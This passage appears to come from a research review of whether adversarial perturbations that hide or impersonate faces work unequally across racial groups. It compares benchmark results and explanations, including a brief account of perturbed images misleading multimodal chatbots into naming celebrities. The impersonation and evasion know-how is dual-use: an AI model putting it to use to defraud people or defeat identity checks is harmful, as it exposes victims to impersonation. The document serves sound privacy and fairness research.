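In the earlier illustration, the same-group target is 81.4 degrees from the source, the different-group target is 90 degrees from it, and two embeddings match if they are at most 69.5 degrees apart. Suppose the perturbation transfers only partially, so that the victim's embedding moves only a fixed fraction of the way from the source to the target.

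| Share of the way covered | Same-group target | Different-group target |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | matches the target and the source | matches only the source |
| 80% | matches the target and the source | matches only the target |

When the altered face has moved 15% of the way to the target, impersonation works only if the target is from the same group. At 80%, it works for either target, but the person in the picture escapes recognition only if the target is from another group. The altered face has moved 65 degrees towards the same-group target, which is still close enough to the original to match. Higher similarity between strangers thus makes impersonation easier, but makes it harder to hide by impersonating someone. An untargeted attack avoids the second problem because it pushes the embedding directly away from the original instead of towards a similar face.

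So the threshold could help explain the remark in *Face-Off* if the attacks failed to hide people's identities. It cannot explain why White faces reached their targets most often on FaceNet, since members of compact groups should have reached theirs more easily. It also doesn't explain the chatbot results, because the chatbots answered with a name and the researchers had no match threshold to apply.

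Chandrasekaran and colleagues' scoring method adds some uncertainty. They rescaled all confidence scores from 0 to 1 and counted anything above 0.5 as a match, although Face++ supplies a threshold that varies between comparisons. Some faces they counted as recognised might have fallen below the Face++ threshold, or the reverse. If scores run higher for some groups, a common cut-off of 0.5 would affect those groups differently.

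Researchers can test this explanation without computing new perturbations. They would set a separate threshold for each group, so that all groups had the same false match rate on unaltered pictures, and then score the altered pictures again. If the single threshold caused the gap in hiding, the gap should shrink. In the illustration, raising the compact group's threshold from 0.35 to 0.45 would reduce the turn needed to escape recognition from 69.5 to 63.3 degrees and increase the turn needed to impersonate a same-group target from 12 to 18 degrees.

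The threshold mostly adds to the data explanation. Training data may be one reason a group's embeddings are crowded, and the threshold turns that crowding into different outcomes. But the operator sets the threshold and can change it without retraining the model.

### Differences between individuals

In the test by Li and colleagues, one person could impersonate about nine times as many people as another. With differences that large, a few unusual people can produce what looks like a group effect.

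How much this matters depends on the number of people. Suppose that success rates vary between individuals with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and that race has no effect at all. The difference between the averages of two groups of *n* people each then has a standard deviation of

$$20\sqrt{2/n}.$$

This is 16 points for groups of three, as in the chatbot test, and 4 points for groups of 50, as in the FaceNet experiment. With 50 people per group, the 19-point gap between White and Indian faces in the white-box test on FaceNet is unlikely to have arisen by chance. The 8-point gap between White and Black faces could more easily be due to chance.

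The chatbot results could also be due to chance, and showing this requires no assumption about the standard deviation. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, so even the most extreme split, in which the three Black celebrities had the three lowest success rates, would happen by chance one time in 20. Testing several groups and both genders makes it more likely that at least one comparison will look striking.

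Distinctiveness could matter, because a person whose embedding lies far from everybody else's is hard to impersonate and hard to turn into someone else. This fits the wording of *Face-Off*, which refers to "particular identities", but it doesn't fit minority groups in general, since the embeddings of two strangers from the same minority group are usually closer together than those of two White strangers. Distinctiveness could explain the failures only if it belonged to a few individuals who happened to be from minorities.

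A person's fame could also affect whether an attack transfers. VGGFace2 and CASIA consist largely of photographs of celebrities, with an average of about 360 per person in VGGFace2 and 50 in CASIA. A surrogate trained on many pictures of Obama may have learned details specific to those pictures. Perturbations that exploit these details would transfer to a service trained on the same pictures, but perhaps not to other services.

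Fame matters more directly for a chatbot, which can't name a target it doesn't recognise. It also can't name a source it doesn't recognise, even in an unaltered picture. Obscurity would therefore make targeted attacks succeed less often and make attacks seem better at hiding the source, which matches the results for Black celebrities. Kanye West, Beyoncé and Samuel L. Jackson are well known, but asking each model to name the people in the unaltered photographs would show whether it recognises them.

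Chance differences between a few people could explain the failures even if the training data were unbiased. Another possibility, a variant of the training-data explanation, is that the data contain too few photographs of an individual rather than too few people from a group. This is worth testing because Gwilliam found that adding photographs of the same people often improved accuracy more than adding people did. Researchers could compare people from the same group who have many or few photographs in the surrogate's training set.

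### Finding and cropping the face

Face-Off can perturb a face only if its detector finds the face first. The detector is 95% accurate overall, but its accuracy could differ widely between groups. For example, if minority faces made up a fifth of the total, the detector could find 97% of majority faces and 87% of minority faces and still average 95%. In that hypothetical case, 13% of minority faces would go online unprotected, compared with 3% of majority faces.

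A face missed by the platform's detector has the opposite effect, because the service then names nobody and the user stays hidden. Poorer detection of minority faces could therefore weaken or strengthen their protection, depending on whether the user's or the platform's detector fails. The remark in *Face-Off* cannot refer to faces missed on the user's side, because it concerns faces that the team had perturbed "extensively". Chandrasekaran and colleagues also exclude pictures on which the detector fails from the cases their system is meant to handle.

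Inaccurate cropping is a more plausible explanation. Face-Off shrinks the detected face to the size the surrogate requires, computes the perturbation, enlarges it and adds it to the photograph. The service then finds, crops and resizes the face again using its own method. If the second crop is slightly displaced, the perturbation no longer lines up with the features it was computed for.

To see how sensitive an attack could be to misalignment, suppose the perturbation consists of vertical stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave with a wavelength of eight pixels. The correlation between the pattern and a copy shifted sideways by *d* pixels is cos(2π*d*/8), which is 0.71 for one pixel and zero for two. If the victim model responded only to stripes in exactly the right place, a two-pixel shift would remove the effect, and amplifying the perturbation would not restore it. Real networks tolerate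 small shifts to some extent, so the actual loss should be smaller.

A mismatch between the surrogate's and the service's face crops would explain why some heavy perturbations do nothing, which perturbation size can't explain. But the crops would have to differ more for minority faces, and neither *Face-Off* nor the FaceNet experiment reports crops by group. *Face-Off*'s perturbations transferred both when the team submitted the whole photograph and when they cropped it first, but these tests used only the pair of Damon and DiCaprio.

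In their experiment with degraded pictures, Cuellar and colleagues set their software to compute an embedding even when the detector found no face. Some of the missed matches they recorded for Asian and Black women may therefore have been caused by bad crops rather than by the recognition network.

Detection and cropping can't explain the chatbot results, because that attack altered whole pictures and the models received whole pictures. If detection and cropping caused the other failures, biased training data could still be responsible, but it would be the detector's data rather than the recognition network's. A detector is trained on its own photographs, which may also include too few minority faces, and balancing the recognition network's data wouldn't fix that.

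### Matching explanations to observations

The table compares the six explanations with the four main observations. "Possible" means the explanation would produce the observation under conditions the researchers did not measure.

| Explanation | Chandrasekaran and colleagues: heavy perturbations of some minority identities failed on services | Rosenberg and colleagues: perturbations of majority faces transferred better | Kim and colleagues: FairFace pictures transferred worse at equal norm | *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*: few targeted successes with Black celebrities |
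|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Only if success meant reaching the target | No, same-race and other-race targets reported separately | No, untargeted attack | No, Black-to-Black pairs also did poorly |
| Perturbation size | Poorly, because of the amplification | Yes | No | No, same limit for everyone |
| Image quality, lighting, pose | Possible | Possible | Yes, at least in part | Possible |
| Single threshold | Only if success meant hiding the source | No, predicts the opposite | Unlikely, FairFace pictures escaped the surrogate more easily | No |
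| Individual traits | Possible | Only a small part, with 50 people per group | Unlikely across whole collections | Possible, with three people per group |
| Detection and cropping | Possible for cropping | Possible | Possible | No |

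## Who is protected and who is exposed

When a perturbation fails, the system still matches the altered face to the person in the picture. This exposes someone who used the perturbation to hide from a platform, but protects someone a fraudster was trying to impersonate.

### One failure, four people

A Black user who perturbs her holiday pictures so that a platform will not tag her may not find out if the perturbation fails, because checking would mean sending the picture to the service she wants to avoid. She might then post pictures she would otherwise have kept private, although this is a guess, not a measured effect. The evidence is mixed on whether such failures affect minority users more often. Black and Indian faces were the hardest to hide in the white-box test by Rosenberg and colleagues, but the attack in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* hid most of the Black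 celebrities from two of the four chatbots.

The same weakness protects a Black bank customer whom a fraudster tries to impersonate. Attacks on the chatbots, for example, seldom produced a Black celebrity's name. This protection lasts only while the attacker knows little about the system. Kim and colleagues needed only similarity scores from Amazon's Rekognition to overcome it for targets from the mostly non-White FairFace collection. When they attacked a network whose parameters they knew, they succeeded against such targets in at least 96.9% of attempts.

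Privacy tools can also put bystanders in the customer's position. When a user perturbs a picture to pass as somebody else, that person's name gets attached to it, so the bystander is spared if the perturbation fails. *Fairly Private* (Noiret, Ravi and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people want to avoid wrong identifications as well as correct ones.

A failed attack by a Black impersonator protects the person being impersonated. On Rekognition, the Black faces that Kim's team generated passed as their targets less often than the White ones, but this was no longer true once the team used the service's scores. A company that tested its system only with transferred attacks could therefore overestimate its security against Black impersonators.

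In the fourth case, which involves no attack, a shop's camera matches a customer with a stranger on a list of suspected thieves. The evidence of unequal treatment is strongest here, because non-White groups had several times the false match rate of White people in most tests. Poor transfer of attacks does not help this customer, because nobody perturbed a picture. Protection against impersonators does not make up for the extra false matches either, because a well-informed attacker can overcome it.

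### The FairDeFace experiments

*FairDeFace* (Moosavi Khorzooghi, Thota and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of unequal protection, comparing seven obfuscation methods in more than 500 experiments. Only one of them, Fawkes, uses adversarial perturbations. Its designers expected a tracker to collect and train on people's altered photographs, then fail to recognise those people in ordinary ones.

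The team used four balanced test sets. BFW has 100 people for each combination of two genders and four races, with 25 photographs of each person. DemogPairs also has 100 people per group, with 18 photographs of each person, but no Indian faces. The other two are RFW, which is balanced by race, and a selection of 3,624 women and 3,624 men from CelebA. The team tested Fawkes only on BFW and DemogPairs.

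In the verification test, a recogniser compared each altered picture with the original. In the identification test, a classifier trained on 80% of each person's pictures had to identify the person in the remaining pictures. For Fawkes, the classifier trained on altered pictures and had to identify people in unaltered ones. The team ran the identification test on everybody together and also separately within each demographic group, which represents an attacker who already knows the person's race and gender. The table shows average results in percent.

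| Method | What it does to the face | Pictures processed | Hidden in verification | Hidden in identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | replaces it with coarse squares | 100 | 93 | 96–99 |
| K-Same | averages it with similar faces | 99 | 42 | 93–94 |
| DP-Snow | turns a share of the pixels grey | 100 | 58 | 73–79 |
| Fawkes, strongest setting | adds an adversarial perturbation | 72 | 2 | 31–37 |
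| CIAGAN | generates a new face | 85 | 39 | 91–97 |
| DeepPrivacy | generates a new face | 100 | 70 | 94–97 |
| DeepPrivacy2 | generates a new face | 100 | 76 | 94–96 |

To measure fairness, the team compared groups in pairs, dividing the success rate of the worse-protected group by that of the better-protected one. It counted a pair as biased if this ratio was at most 1 − ε, using five tolerances ε from 0.02 to 0.2. A method's average bias is the share of all pairs that are biased. A group's demographic bias is the share of other groups that are better protected than it by this test.

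### Fawkes by race and gender

In verification, Fawkes hid 1.1% of the faces on BFW and 3.9% on DemogPairs. By the ratio test, it was unfair to Black men on both datasets and to Asian men and women on DemogPairs, and it protected men less than women. Even at the loosest tolerance, 86% of group pairs on BFW and 73% on DemogPairs counted as biased.

These figures are based on very few successes. If each processed picture gave one comparison, a rate of 1.1% would mean about 23 hidden pictures per group on BFW. Two groups with the same true rate would then fail the test at the loosest tolerance nearly half the time by chance. Since 86% is well above that, some of the differences are probably real, but they hardly matter to users. If Fawkes hid 1.5% of one group and 0.75% of another, the recogniser would still identify 98.5% of the first group and 99.25% of the second, even though the ratio of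 0.5 looks like severe bias.

For methods that work well, the ratio has the opposite fault. If a method hides 98% of one group and 96% of another, the ratio is about 0.98 and passes at all but the strictest tolerance, although people in the second group are twice as likely to remain exposed. Moosavi Khorzooghi and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend smaller tolerances for systems with higher success rates.

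The identification test is closer to what Fawkes was designed for. In that test, the classifier failed to identify 31% to 37% of the pictures altered with Fawkes, compared with 15% to 17% of unaltered pictures. Black men were also not consistently the worst protected. In the within-group version of the test, Fawkes gave the worst protection to White and Indian men on BFW and to Asian people on DemogPairs.

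To find out why Fawkes does so badly, the team compared the parts of the face Fawkes changes most with the parts the recogniser relies on most. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for Black women to 0.13 for Asian men. This weak overlap may help explain why Fawkes fails for everyone, but it does not explain the differences between groups, since the correlation for Black men, 0.10, lies between those for White women and White men.

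### Faces that the software loses

Fawkes produced no altered picture for 16% of the photographs in BFW and 51% of those in DemogPairs. CIAGAN failed on 15% overall. Both often failed disproportionately on Asian women and Black men. The FairDeFace team attributes the failures to the face detectors built into the two methods, but that can't fully explain Fawkes's failures. Its detector, MTCNN, found nearly every face when the team tested it separately, and K-Same, which also uses MTCNN, processed 99% of its pictures.

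Users at least notice this kind of failure, unlike a perturbation that does not transfer, but they still have to choose between posting the picture unprotected and not posting it. On DemogPairs, Fawkes altered 49% of the pictures and hid 3.9% of the altered pictures in verification, so it protected about 2% of the pictures it received.

A detector can also weaken protection without anyone noticing. Noiret and colleagues studied surveillance cameras whose operators need to know that somebody is present, but not who. They blurred each face as much as possible while a detector could still find it. The detector stopped finding non-White faces at lower levels of blur, so those faces were blurred less, with a median strength of 0.109 relative to face size, compared with 0.133 for White faces. A classifier trained on clear photographs then recognised 56% of the non-White faces and 37% of the White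 ones.

When they used pixelation instead, the median strength was the same for both groups, and the classifier recognised 41% and 42%. This suggests that the detector caused much of the gap under blurring. No perturbation had to transfer between networks, so protection can be unequal even without the mechanism suspected in *Face-Off*.

### Image quality and the direction of bias

Photo quality affected the FairDeFace results. BFW's photographs are so poor that one detector found 28% of the faces and another found almost none, although both found nearly all the faces in the other test sets. K-Same hid 27% of faces in verification on BFW but 79% on DemogPairs. At a tolerance of 0.1, DeepPrivacy showed no bias between any two races on BFW, but showed bias for two thirds of the pairs on RFW. The test sets contain different people, so photo quality may not explain all of these differences. The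 team concludes that fairness depends more on the obfuscation method and the recogniser than on the test set.

One might expect obfuscation to work better for groups that a system recognises less well. This was roughly true of Face++, which the team tested with the three methods that generate new faces. Face++ was worst at verifying Asian faces, and all three methods hid Asian people best.

The rule that faces a model recognises well are harder to hide did not hold consistently for ArcFace. ArcFace was biased against Asian people in ordinary recognition on DemogPairs, yet every method except CIAGAN was also biased against them when hiding their faces. Black men fit the rule better, since ArcFace recognised them well and most methods hid them badly, although the paper's introduction names them as the group disadvantaged in both recognition and hiding.

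### A benchmark with smaller gaps

In *How Private is Private?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach the more reassuring conclusion that the 12 privacy methods they tested are largely "demographic-agnostic". Five of the methods were adversarial perturbations. The test set had 99,928 pictures of 2,069 people, balanced by gender and across seven ethnic groups. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on a combination of privacy, image quality and how much other information about the face survives. No method's score differed by more than 0.035 between women and men or by more than 0.064 between ethnic groups. Averaged over the methods, Black faces had the lowest scores and East Asian faces the highest.

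A combined score can hide a gap in privacy. PGD, a basic perturbation attack, had the widest range of scores across ethnic groups. If that range came entirely from the privacy component, privacy would differ between groups by about 0.04, more than a third of its average of 0.113. TIP-IM, which had the best overall score, had a range of only 0.014, but because of how the score combines its components, this could correspond to a privacy difference of about 0.05 on an average of 0.496.

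The photographs were also unusually good, because the team discarded heavily blurred ones and used software to restore low-resolution ones. If bad photographs cause part of the gap in other tests, the gap should be smaller here. The two benchmarks therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The FairDeFace ratio magnifies small differences when success is rare, and the combined score can hide differences in privacy.

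### What an altered face still reveals

Rosenberg and colleagues point to another harm, which they call a new privacy incursion. A perturbed face can reveal a person's demographic group even when it hides their identity, because the face tends to stay in that group. A race classifier changed its prediction for only 8% of people.

The benchmark by Wei and colleagues gives a better measurement because it tests both whether a method hides identity and whether gender and ethnicity remain readable. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, TIP-IM hid 93% of the faces from the recognisers. Agreement between a classifier's outputs for the original and altered pictures, where 1 means identical outputs, was still 0.88 for gender and 0.70 for ethnicity. CIAGAN, which replaces the face, hid 96% and reduced agreement to 0.55 and 0.29. In a small study of human viewers, though, 22 raters still judged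 that the original and the TIP-IM version showed the same person in 91% of pairs.

Wei's team considers this agreement an advantage because many uses of an altered picture depend on the person's apparent age, gender or expression. Preserving gender and ethnicity probably does little harm in holiday pictures, but it could matter a great deal to a protester if the authorities sort photographs by ethnicity. None of these studies measured such consequences. The original picture already revealed these attributes, but users may wrongly think the perturbation hides them.

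Even if a classifier is equally accurate for every group, the leak exposes minorities more. Suppose a platform knows 1,000 people, of whom 750 are White and 50 are Indian. An adversary who learns that a hidden person is White still has 750 candidates, but one who learns that the person is Indian has only 50. If half of each group are women, also learning the person's gender reduces the candidates to 375 for a White person and 25 for an Indian person.

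### Equal success or equal visibility

Rosenberg and colleagues compare groups both by how often obfuscation succeeds and by how strong a perturbation success requires. The first comparison should hold visibility equal, and the second should hold success equal. Suppose that a method hides these invented shares of users from a service:

| Perturbation norm | White users hidden | Black users hidden |
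|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | 90% | 80% |

At a norm of 6, the success rate is 20 percentage points lower for Black users than for White users. To hide 80% of each group, the method needs a norm of 6 for White users and 8 for Black users, which is a third larger. If an attack stops early on Black faces, at a norm of 4, but reaches 6 on White faces, the success rates are 40% and 80%. That 40-point gap doesn't measure either of these disparities, because it mixes a difference in strength with a difference in how well perturbations of equal strength work.

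For most users, success at equal visibility is the more useful measure. They can see how much a tool has changed their picture but not whether the platform still recognises them, so they are likely to choose the strength by eye. This measure also works when no acceptable perturbation can hide some faces, which makes equal success impossible. Visibility at equal success suits a developer who can test against the victim model and wants to promise everybody the same protection, because it shows how much visible distortion each group would have to accept.

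Changes with equal norm are only roughly equal in visibility, since a change of the same size may stand out more on some skin tones. A fair test would have people rate how visible the changes are. It would also count as exposed every picture a tool fails to process, because otherwise a tool could look fair by rejecting the faces it handles badly.
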